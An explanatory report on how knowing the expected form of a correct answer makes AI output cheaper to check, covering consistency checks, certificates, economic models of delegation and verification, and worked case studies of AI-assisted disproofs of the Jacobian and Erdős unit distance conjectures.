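# How Knowing the Form of a Correct Answer Affects the Checking of AI Output

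## Why checking is costly and what an expected form saves

Verifying AI output means finding out whether something an AI system has produced, such as a mathematical proof, a program, a data analysis or a legal brief, is correct. It resembles the checking that editors, auditors and referees have always done, and many of its methods are older than computers. In the 2020s, the time needed to produce such work fell relative to the time needed to check it. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can write in minutes what takes a skilled person days, but people read no faster than before, and the output reads just as smoothly when it is wrong.

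Producing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and time, which kept out a good deal of unreliable work, as Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*. AI has weakened that filter by making papers easier to write, but checking them has not become easier to the same degree. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began to require that survey articles in computer science pass peer review first, because AI had made papers without new results so quick to write. Software firms have the same problem. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray reports that AI systems now write more code than anyone can realistically review line by line, and that "often, the code ships anyway".

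Arguments are hard to check partly because they are written in prose. An author has in mind a web of claims, evidence and assumptions, but writes it down as a linear text. To check the argument, a reader must rebuild the web by finding the central claims, locating the support for each, and working out what the author took for granted. Ma points out that the author works out this structure once, while every reader who wants to verify it must work it out again. If an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been such a structure behind it.

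*Verification cost* is the time, money and expertise someone needs to find out whether an output is correct. It depends on the method. A *line-by-line check* means following every step of an output or redoing the work, and usually has a high verification cost. *Acceptance at face value* means using the output without checking its content. A *form check* falls between the two. It is a quick test of whether an output looks the way a correct answer must look, made without following how anyone arrived at it. It requires an *expected form*, which is whatever the checker can say about a correct answer before seeing it, including its type, units, size, sign, limiting cases, structure and relation to known results. (Software testers use the term *test oracle* for any means of determining whether a program's output is correct.) Checking is meant to prevent *false acceptance*, which is taking a wrong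 output as right, whether after checking it or after deciding not to.

### One sum and one factorisation

Suppose an AI assistant reports that 47 × 83 = 3,910. A reader can test this without doing the multiplication. The product should be near 50 × 80, or 4,000, and 3,910 is. The reader can also cast out nines. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, so the reader can reduce each factor to a single digit by repeatedly adding its digits, multiply the results, and check that the reported product reduces to the same digit. Both 47 and 83 reduce to 11 and then 2, so the product must reduce to 2 × 2, or 4. The reported answer reduces to 13 and then 4, so it passes this test too. But 7 × 3 is 21, so the product must end in 1. Since 3,910 ends in 0, it is wrong, and the correct answer is 3,901.

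Casting out nines missed the error because the wrong answer is the right one with two digits swapped, and swapping digits never changes their sum. The method does better against random errors, missing about one in nine. The last-digit test misses about one in ten, and the two together miss about one in ninety. If the assistant had reported 3,991, the answer would have passed both tests and the size check despite being wrong by 90.

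Each of these tests is a *consistency check*, a form check that every correct answer passes but some wrong answers pass too. John D. Cook's *Automation and Validation* (2025) gives two more examples: checking that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs, and checking that a physical calculation conserves energy. Such checks are easy to run and can show that something is wrong, but passing one rules out only one kind of error.

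A *certificate* is something delivered with an answer, or the answer itself, that proves the answer correct with far less work than finding it takes. Suppose a request for two factors of 8,633 returns 89 and 97. Someone looking for them by hand would try the primes in order, and 89 is the twenty-fourth. Checking them takes one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8,633, and no wrong pair can pass it. The check works no matter who found the factors or whether they guessed. The multiplication doesn't prove that 89 and 97 are themselves prime, which needs a separate check.

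The most general certificate is a formal proof, written in a language that a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq can check step by step. Writing one by hand is usually too tedious to be worthwhile, so Cook suggests having AI write both the result and the formal proof. If the proof is bad, the proof assistant rejects it. The proof assistant could have a bug, but a wrong result would get through only if the faulty proof exploited that bug. Cook thinks it "far more likely that you're trying to prove the wrong thing", and gives an example. While working for Amazon's drone program, he looked into collision avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The proof held for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, but nobody would need the software under those conditions.

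The same gap is wider in ordinary form checks. The economist Yoram Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* illustrates it with an orange. Weighing an orange is easy and accurate, but the buyer wants juice and taste, which the skin hides. Likewise, an expected form is useful to the extent that the features it makes easy to check are related to whether the answer is correct.

### What a passed check is worth

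An AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, Cook notes, provided someone can identify the other 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the worth of a form check in doing so. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and a check that passes 98% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 882 right answers pass, along with 20 wrong ones, and the chance that a passed output is right is

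882 / (882 + 20) = 97.8%.

Now suppose that wrong answers pass 80% of the time. The same 882 right answers pass, but so do 80 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 882 / 962, or 91.7%. The checker has done the same work but knows barely more than before starting. About one in 45 accepted answers is wrong in the first case, and about one in 12 in the second.

The two tests look similar to the checker because most outputs pass either one. They differ in the ratio of the pass rate for correct answers to the pass rate for wrong ones. A test that every correct answer passes is useless if every wrong answer passes it too. For the first test the ratio is 0.98 / 0.20, or 4.9, so a pass raises the odds that the output is correct from 9:1 to 44:1. For the second it is about 1.2, and a pass raises the odds only from 9:1 to 11:1.

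A strict consistency check would fail no right answers, but in this example 2% of them fail, because people misapply checks and the expectation is sometimes mistaken. Of the 98 outputs that fail the stronger test, 18 are right. Only 38 fail the weaker test, and the same 18 make up nearly half of them, so failing a weak test is also poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

Both pass rates depend on what the outputs look like as well as on the test. AI output is "plausible by construction", in Cook's phrase. A clerk who drops a decimal point produces an answer of the wrong size, but a system trained to imitate correct answers will often get the size, layout and tone right even when something else is wrong. A test that caught most human slips may therefore let through a much larger share of AI errors, and the new rate cannot be inferred from the old one. The starting error rate also matters.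 If half of the outputs were wrong, an output that passed the stronger test would be only 83% likely to be right.

### How long to check, and when not to bother

A check also takes time, and someone has to decide whether to spend it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat this as the choice of a rational worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then put some effort, s, into checking what comes back. If the AI has made an error, the worker finds it with probability

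φ(s) = 1 − exp(−αs).

A worker who puts no effort into checking finds no errors, and each additional bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. The number α, the worker's "verification reliability", determines how quickly the errors found increase with effort. A worker with a high α finds most errors after a brief look, and one with an α of zero finds none, however long they look. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand.

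A stripped-down version with money in it shows what follows. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, that each error nobody catches costs 1,000, that checking time costs 100 an hour, and that putting right a caught error costs nothing. With s in hours, the expected cost of one output is

100 × exp(−αs) + 100 × s.

The first term is the expected loss from missed errors, which starts at 10% of 1,000 and shrinks with checking. The second is the checker's time. For α above 1, the total is lowest at s = ln(α)/α. For α of 1 or less, every minute of checking adds more to the total than it removes, so the total is lowest at s = 0.

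| α | Best checking time | Errors caught | Expected cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.35 hours | 50% | 85 |
| 5 | 0.32 hours | 80% | 52 |
| 20 | 0.15 hours | 95% | 20 |

A person with an α of 1 would find a respectable 63% of errors in an hour. But that hour saves 63 on average and costs 100, so it is rational for them to accept the output without checking, even though they know that one output in ten is wrong. A person with an α of 5 finds 80% of errors in about 19 minutes, so skipping the check would be careless.

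Knowing the expected form of an answer can raise α. Someone who knows that the product must end in 1 can reject 3,910 in a second instead of having to multiply. Huang and colleagues do not discuss expected forms, so this reading of α is this report's own. It fits imperfectly because their curve approaches 100% with enough checking time, whereas a form check catches some errors at once and never catches the rest, however often it is repeated. Casting out nines, for example, cannot detect two swapped digits. The model therefore explains well why people without expectations give up on checking, but it overestimates how many errors people catch when they rely on a single expectation.

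In the example, when the checker spends the optimal amount of time, the share of outputs that are wrong and get past the checker equals the hourly cost divided by the product of α and the loss. For an α of 5, that is 100 / 5,000, or 2%. This share doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, as long as that rate is at least 2%. If the AI improves from 10% errors to 5%, the checker cuts the time from 19 minutes to 11 and still lets through 2%. At an error rate of 2%, the checker stops checking altogether. Until the error rate falls below 2%, a better AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through.

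The full model has an option that the example leaves out, which is to do the task by hand. Write d for the probability that the worker delegates, and p_w and p_a for the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right. The task then succeeds with probability

(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The task succeeds if the worker does it correctly, if the AI does, or if the AI fails and the worker notices and gets it right on the second attempt. The probability of success and the worker's costs are both linear in d, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice is always manual work, delegation without checking, or delegation with checking, and that a very small difference in ability can move a worker from one to another. A slight gain in α can take someone from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking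 the output carefully. A slight loss of speed at manual work can take a poor checker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything without checking. The change is gradual only between unchecked and checked delegation, where checking effort grows from zero, as it does in the example just above an α of 1.

These choices are best for the worker, but the employer may have much more to lose. If workers in the example bear only 200 of the 1,000 lost when an error is missed, a worker with an α of 5 stops checking because it is no longer worthwhile. The employer would still have wanted that worker to spend the 19 minutes checking.

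Huang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with example figures. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose one worker is too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile, and doing the task by hand costs 1.5. Delegating saves that 1.5 and gives up 10% of 14, which is 1.4, so the worker delegates without checking. The employer gives up 2.6 and recovers 0.45. A slightly quicker colleague, for whom the task costs 1.3, keeps doing it by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the colleague gives up only 0.7 by delegating and so delegates too. The employer is then 0.91 worse off on that colleague's task than with the less accurate AI.

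The model is fitted to data only once, on a small sample. Huang and colleagues took one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings and counted how often the diagnosis matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. Out of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone (44.7%) and 15 right with the AI's help (39.5%), while the AI alone got 14 right (36.8%). From these rates and the time spent per case, they derive an α of 0.108, meaning that the clinician spent a lot of time checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate depends on a single case that the AI got wrong alone and the clinician got right with its help. The researchers present it as a demonstration of how to fit the model and do not claim to have validated the model.

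If an employer can observe checking, paying for it leads more workers to check and, in the paper's figures, narrows the range of workers whose use of AI does harm. But the payment buys effort, which is worth little when a worker's α is very low. Workers could usually reach the employer's standard more cheaply by raising α itself.

### Is checking the limit on growth?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, carry this choice from one worker to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can operate with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.) They hold that "the binding constraint on growth is no longer intelligence" and put in its place the human capacity to verify. In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

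wage × feedback time / experience,

where feedback time is how long the world takes to show whether the work was any good. For a compiler error that is milliseconds, for a venture capital investment years. Experience comes into the formula because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it, which is about as close as the model gets to an expected form.

Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to automate if the AI does it for less than a human wage and a person can verify it for less than the task's verification budget. They call the tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. The "Measurability Gap" is the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify, and they expect it to widen. Firms have good private reasons to deploy work that falls into the gap without checking it, and its errors accumulate unnoticed. They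 argue that AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could verify these in seconds.

Their model does not require anyone to understand how an output was produced. They distinguish "easy verification", as with a new mathematical proof, from "shaky verification", as when chemists synthesised thalidomide before biologists could test for its long-term effects. More expertise does not always make checking cheaper. If pay rises faster than experience, an expert with four times the experience might take a quarter of the time at eight times the rate, and so cost twice as much. Experts may also become scarcer, because people learn what a right answer looks like by doing routine work, which AI takes over first.

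Catalini and colleagues' paper is theoretical. They chose the verification formula rather than estimating it, and the widening gap follows largely from the premise that computing power grows and human attention does not. The economist Tom Cunningham had questioned that premise two months before their paper appeared. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) expects AI to make checking easier too. He predicts that documents will come with a checklist, filled in by several language models, stating that the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent and the central idea is new. Mathematicians who run AI proofs through Lean, and programmers who run AI code through tests, already work this way. Cunningham advises asking an AI for an answer together with a way of verifying it. He also thinks readers may come to rely less on an author's reputation, because language models may turn out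 to be better at refereeing than at writing. Others had predicted that readers would rely on reputation more, since they cannot check everything.

Ma doubts that better AI is enough, for two reasons. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become, as long as journals and employers reward plausible work. Better generation also lets one person produce many more papers, and even improved checking has to be applied to each one in turn. Catalini and colleagues add that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. In the previous example, an output that passes two independent checks, each of which lets through 20% of wrong answers, is 99.5% likely to be right. If the second check passes and fails exactly the same outputs as the first, the likelihood stays at 97.8%, so the checker's added confidence is unjustified.

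Cunningham has the stronger argument wherever the AI can supply a certificate, because the multiplication or the proof assistant then does the checking and the AI's blind spots don't affect it. His checklist mixes that case with a weaker one. A program can look up whether the citations in a legal memo are accurate, but "central idea is novel" is another model's opinion. His own examples reflect this difference, since he lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify and whether it fulfils a specification as hard. An AI that writes both the code and the test can misread the specification the same way in both, a weakness that the checker avoids by having an expected form beforehand.

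### When AI output is a credence good

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a third kind, the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Repairs are the standard example. When a car runs again, its owner can tell that the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or a turn of a screw.

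*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is a form check on the repair. It shows that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who can read the damage can also tell whether the part needed replacing. A customer who can make the diagnosis unaided may have no credence problem. The paper cites a Swiss study which found that the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may also differ from other patients in health and habits, so knowledge need not explain the whole difference, but the difference is in the expected direction.

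An AI output is a credence good for a buyer who has no expected form to compare it with and who won't learn from using it whether it was right. An infection prevention plan, one of the documents that Cunningham would like to see machine-checked, is an example. A hospital that follows an AI-written plan and has no outbreak cannot tell whether the plan was good or the hospital was lucky. A nurse who knows the relevant protocols, however, can find a missing step before anyone adopts the plan. The same document can therefore be a credence good for one buyer and a search good for another. The mechanic in these models cheats for profit, while an AI system can be wrong without anyone gaining from it, but the buyer's ignorance is the same in both cases.

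Cheap checking does not guarantee the buyer a better deal. In the model in *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025), an expert sets prices and recommends a treatment, and the buyer can pay to verify the advice. Buyers do best when the cost of verification is between the extremes. They gain nothing when it is prohibitively expensive, because wasteful refusals cancel the benefit, or when it is free, because the expert captures the whole benefit through the price. This result depends on the expert being able to set prices with the buyer's checking in mind.

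When checking is too expensive, it can hurt people who do careful work as well as buyers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a market in which evaluators stop trying to distinguish work that took years of learning from output that took almost none, because doing so costs more than the expected return. Both kinds then compete on price. Producers with higher costs leave, cheap output makes up more of what remains, and the cycle reinforces itself.

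## The Jacobian counterexample that anyone could check

Some AI output is the opposite of a credence good, because anyone who receives it can check whether it is right. On 20 July 2026 (19 July by some accounts), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". The post gave a formula and thanked two friends, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. They were the mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had asked about the problem, and Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5, which Alpöge thanked "for working during the world cup final". The formula was 216 characters long, according to Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87-year-old mathematical conjecture*, and it refuted a conjecture that the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. No paper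 came with the formula, but readers could confirm without one that Alpöge was right.

### What Keller asked

A polynomial is an expression built from variables and numbers by adding and multiplying, such as x²y + 3z. A polynomial map computes each coordinate of a new point from the old point with a polynomial, so in three dimensions it consists of three polynomials in x, y and z. The map is invertible if another polynomial map takes every new point back to where it came from. For example, (x + y², y, z) is invertible because subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it, but (x², y, z) is not, because it sends both (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and no inverse could send that point back to both.

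The Jacobian determinant of a map at a point is the determinant of a three-by-three table showing how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs. Its size is the factor by which the map scales small volumes near that point, and a minus sign means that the map also turns them into their mirror image. Where the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone near that point. The determinant is 1 everywhere for (x + y², y, z), while for (x², y, z) it is 2x, which is zero when x = 0.

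Every invertible polynomial map has a determinant that is the same nonzero number at all points. A map with such a determinant can be undone near every point, and Keller asked whether it can always be undone as a whole. In one dimension the answer is yes, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. The Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus had posed the two-dimensional version in 1884, and in 1998 Stephen Smale put the conjecture on a list of 18 problems for the next century.

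Refuting the conjecture required only a polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant and two points that it sends to the same place. Every counterexample has such a pair of points, because a polynomial map that never merges two points always has a polynomial inverse. The two small maps above show that either property is easy to get without the other. In Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the mathematician Melissa Lee quotes a 2017 remark from an online forum that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that would settle the matter.

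A proof of the conjecture would have had no such expected form. Lee notes that many people claimed to have a proof, including the famous 20th-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and that each attempt turned out to contain a subtle error. If Fable had produced a hundred-page proof, someone would have had to read all of it or translate it for a proof assistant to check.

### The check by hand

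Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y disappears. That leaves a = z = −1/4, while b and c are 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and y² is 9/4. Then

a = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

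b = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), so the map has no inverse of any kind. A specialist could have seen this without any arithmetic, because the third output factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and no output of an invertible polynomial map factors like that.

The determinant is easiest to compute at the origin. Very close to the origin, products of the variables are negligible, so the map is nearly (z, y, 2x). The table of rates there has rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its determinant is −2.

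The determinant's value at one convenient point is only a weak consistency check. If a misprint had turned both 4s in the formula into 5s, the determinant at the origin would still be −2, because the affected terms vanish there. At (1, 1, 1), where they don't vanish, the misprint would change the determinant to 102. The correct formula gives rows (25, 53, 8), (54, 64, 12) and (−7, −3, −1) at that point, so the determinant is −700 − 1,590 + 2,288 = −2.

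### Testing every point by trying one

The conjecture requires the determinant to be constant everywhere, and nobody can try every point. But the determinant is a polynomial, and a polynomial cannot equal −2 at very many points unless it equals −2 at all of them. The outputs a, b and c have degrees 7, 6 and 4, where the degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. Taking a rate of change lowers each degree by one, and every term of the determinant multiplies one entry from each row, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. Adding 2 to it gives zero everywhere if Alpöge is right, and otherwise a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 14.

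The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which several computer scientists found independently in the late 1970s, covers this situation. Take a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and draw each coordinate of a point independently and at random from N numbers. The polynomial is zero at that point with probability at most

d / N.

With one variable, this is the school rule that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. We can then add variables one at a time. If k is the highest power of x in the polynomial, the coefficient of xᵏ is a polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, and it is zero at their chosen values with probability at most (d − k)/N. If it isn't zero, substituting those values leaves a polynomial in x with at most k roots, and the value chosen for x is one of them with probability at most k/N. These bounds add up to d/N.

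If the checker draws the coordinates at random from a million integers, a wrong identity passes with probability at most 14 in a million. A second random point reduces that to about one in five billion. The miss rate of casting out nines assumes random errors, but this bound holds for every wrong polynomial, even one designed to look right, as long as the checker draws the point after seeing the map. By the earlier Bayes' rule reasoning, a pass multiplies the odds that the determinant is −2 everywhere by at least 71,000. Someone who remembered all the failed proofs and gave the formula one chance in a thousand would be almost 99% sure of the determinant after the formula passed at a single random point.

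The arithmetic has to be exact. With coordinates near a million, the intermediate numbers run to more than 80 digits before they cancel, and a program that keeps only 16 digits would lose the −2. Someone who wants certainty can test a grid of small numbers. By the same lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree 14 can vanish on at most 14/15 of a 15 × 15 × 15 grid, so getting −2 at all 3,375 points proves the identity without expanding it.

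### The full check, by computer

A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas as well as numbers, can also multiply everything out in under a second, and every term except −2 cancels. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does this with a few lines of Mathematica.

Other people had already replied to Alpöge with their own checks. According to an early Chinese news report, 李's *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, they used symbolic, numerical and exact rational calculation to confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends distinct points to the same point. The report still described the conjecture as officially unsolved until peer review. That caution makes sense for a long proof, but here a referee could do little except repeat the same calculation.

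Asking an AI about the counterexample would have been less reliable than checking the formula. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude responded that no counterexample existed. Cook calls the determinant calculation "tedious but simple", and its result does not depend on a model's training data.

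Proof assistants removed any remaining doubt about errors in the algebra. Two people posted checks online on the day of the announcement, at least one in Lean. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an archive entry with the same date, uses another proof assistant, Isabelle. It derives all nine rates of change from the formula and proves that the determinant is −2 at every point and that three different points have the same image. It also extends the counterexample to every higher dimension by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help write the proof, and Isabelle checked the final version. The definitions that state the conjecture are short enough for a reader to confirm in a few minutes that the proof is about the right statement.

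### Eighty-seven years against a few minutes

The conjecture stood for 87 years, but checking the refutation takes a few minutes with a pencil. This comparison somewhat overstates the search, because many of the people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture or were interested only in two dimensions. Finding the map was still hard. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes that the determinant of a map of degree seven could have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant. Such a map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, which leaves only 360 to adjust, so trying formulas at random would be hopeless.

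The counterexample was easier to reach than this count suggests. Arno van den Essen, a specialist, had suggested in 1997 that the conjecture might hold in two dimensions and fail in more. Once he knew the counterexample, he found an elementary way to reach it, which he published in September as *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026).

How Fable found the map is still not public. Checking the map cannot reveal that or settle who deserves credit. The mathematician Adrian Vasiu has suggested that AI models had absorbed an earlier draft on the problem that he wrote with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber. Alpöge has since said that the three deserve credit too, to the extent that it is plausible their draft led to the result.

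### Why the map works

The day after the announcement, a mathematician could be certain that the conjecture was false without knowing why. Mathew said that one can check that the formula is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, also quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, compared the result to a tablet from Moses announcing that cancer can be cured. Smale had wanted the problem solved for what people would learn in solving it, and they might not learn that from a certificate.

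Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral fellow at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, soon posted a geometric explanation that he credited to GPT, and on 21 July Tao worked it out with as little advanced mathematics as possible. Tao starts by multiplying polynomials in two variables, here called s and t. A linear polynomial L, such as s + 2t, times a quadratic Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as L, with the other two making up Q. Multiplication therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic and cannot be undone. But it can be undone near any one pair, provided L and Q have no common factor and their scale is fixed, because a small change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly and it remains clear which of them was L.

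This is the combination that a counterexample needs, but in too many dimensions. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale with a condition that also keeps L and Q from sharing a factor. He then keeps only the cubics in which s²t has the coefficient 1. The remaining pairs turn out to form ordinary three-dimensional space, after a polynomial change of coordinates. In those coordinates, multiplication is Alpöge's map up to trivial changes, and the output (a, b, c) stands for the cubic

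(c/2)s³ + s²t + (b/2)st² + at³.

The three points' common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), stands for s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The points looked arbitrary, but each corresponds to choosing one of the three factors as L.

The explanation also shortens the check. Wherever x is not zero, let p = 1/x and q = y + 1/x, where −q is the value of s/t at which L is zero. The first two outputs then simplify to

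a = q² + pq − cq³

b = 4q + 2p − 3cq².

The determinant of (a, b, c) with respect to (p, q, c) is −2p, and that of (p, q, c) with respect to (x, y, z) is x. By the chain rule, the whole determinant is −2p times x, which is −2. The whole determinant is a polynomial, so it is also −2 where x is zero.

Tao verifies one step of his account by calculation but does not fully explain it. Up to symmetry, there are three ways to cut the set of cubics down to three dimensions, and he finds that only one yields ordinary space. He says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for this. Others have explained different parts. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, derive from simple properties which products of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. By 23 July David Speyer had described the map in terms of the tangent lines of a plane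 curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended that idea to build counterexamples in every higher dimension, including maps that send as many typical points as one likes to the same place. Those maps came from understanding why Alpöge's formula works, and rechecking the formula would never have produced them.

The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, though Monash Lens reports that computations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100. A counterexample would have the same form as before, with two polynomials instead of three, and would be just as easy to check. But if the conjecture is true in two dimensions, only a proof can establish it, and proposed proofs of that case have often been wrong, including the first, which Kraus gave in 1884 in the paper that posed the question.

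## The unit distance proof that contradicted expectations

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Most specialists had expected the conjecture to be true, and the disproof used a kind of number theory that few people working on such problems knew well. Only specialists could check this counterexample, whereas anyone could check by hand the Jacobian counterexample that a different AI system produced two months later.

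### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

A grid does better if the distance counted is longer than its spacing. In the grid of whole-number points, (0, 0) has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the signs and the order can vary. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, is a sum of two squares in four ways, so a distance of √1,105 gives 32 neighbours and about 16n pairs. Each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But it also calls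 for a larger grid, and each such prime is bigger than the last. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. He expected that, for every fixed δ above zero, any n points would have fewer than n^(1 + δ) unit pairs once n is large enough. OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs. The original proof gives no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that 0.014 works.

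### The route through number fields

If we write the point (x, y) as the complex number x + yi, two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1 and gives one of the 12 neighbours above. Erdős's grid has many unit distances because many such numbers occur as differences between its points. Those points belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding a root of some polynomial, in this case i, to the fractions. The degree of the field is the number of fractions needed to specify one element, which here is two.

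The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick another field and take larger and larger grids in it. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explains why this looks hopeless. The count matches Erdős's old bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the window size fixed and let the degree of the field grow without limit.

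The nine mathematicians' simplified proof shows why that helps. From a field of degree 2f it produces at most Aᶠ points, and twice the number of unit pairs among them is at least Bᶠ. Since A and B stay the same as f grows, the exponent is at least log B / log A for every field in the sequence, which is above 1 whenever B is greater than A. Their ratio is

B / A = π(k + 1) / (18r³),

where r limits how complicated the fields are (it bounds their root discriminant, in technical terms) and k is a whole number that the prover can choose freely. A large enough k finishes the proof, provided that fields of ever higher degree exist with the same r. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that they do, from a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich.

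### Why nobody could plug in numbers

One polynomial map was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but no single arrangement of points could refute Erdős's conjecture, because it only limits what happens as n grows without bound. A disproof has to describe infinitely many arrangements and prove that every one has enough pairs, so checking this kind of counterexample means checking a proof.

Testing a few of the arrangements would not have helped either. Even with Sawin's exponent, n^1.014 exceeds the plain grid's 2n pairs only when n is above 3 × 10²¹. The simplified proof has r = 510,510 and an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. By its formulas, the number of points in even the smallest arrangement has more than six quintillion digits.

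One quick check of the answer's form was available. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that n points have at most a constant times n^(4/3) unit pairs, so a claim of n^1.4 must be wrong. An exponent of 1.014 passes this check, but so would a mistaken proof with any other exponent between 1 and 4/3. Most specialists would also have asked whether the answer agreed with Erdős's conjecture, and the correct answer does not. The evidence for the conjecture was respectable, because nobody had improved on the grid since 1946 and mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane. None of this proved it for ordinary distance, though, so an answer that contradicted the conjecture was surprising but not necessarily wrong.

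### Nine readers

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory in it, especially Golod and Shafarevich's construction. Litt had hardly worked on the unit distance problem, but writes that "it did not take long" to convince himself that the solution was correct. Victor Wang attributes the smooth checking partly to the argument's short length. The digested version takes a few pages and requires one or two semesters of graduate number theory, and Wang suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

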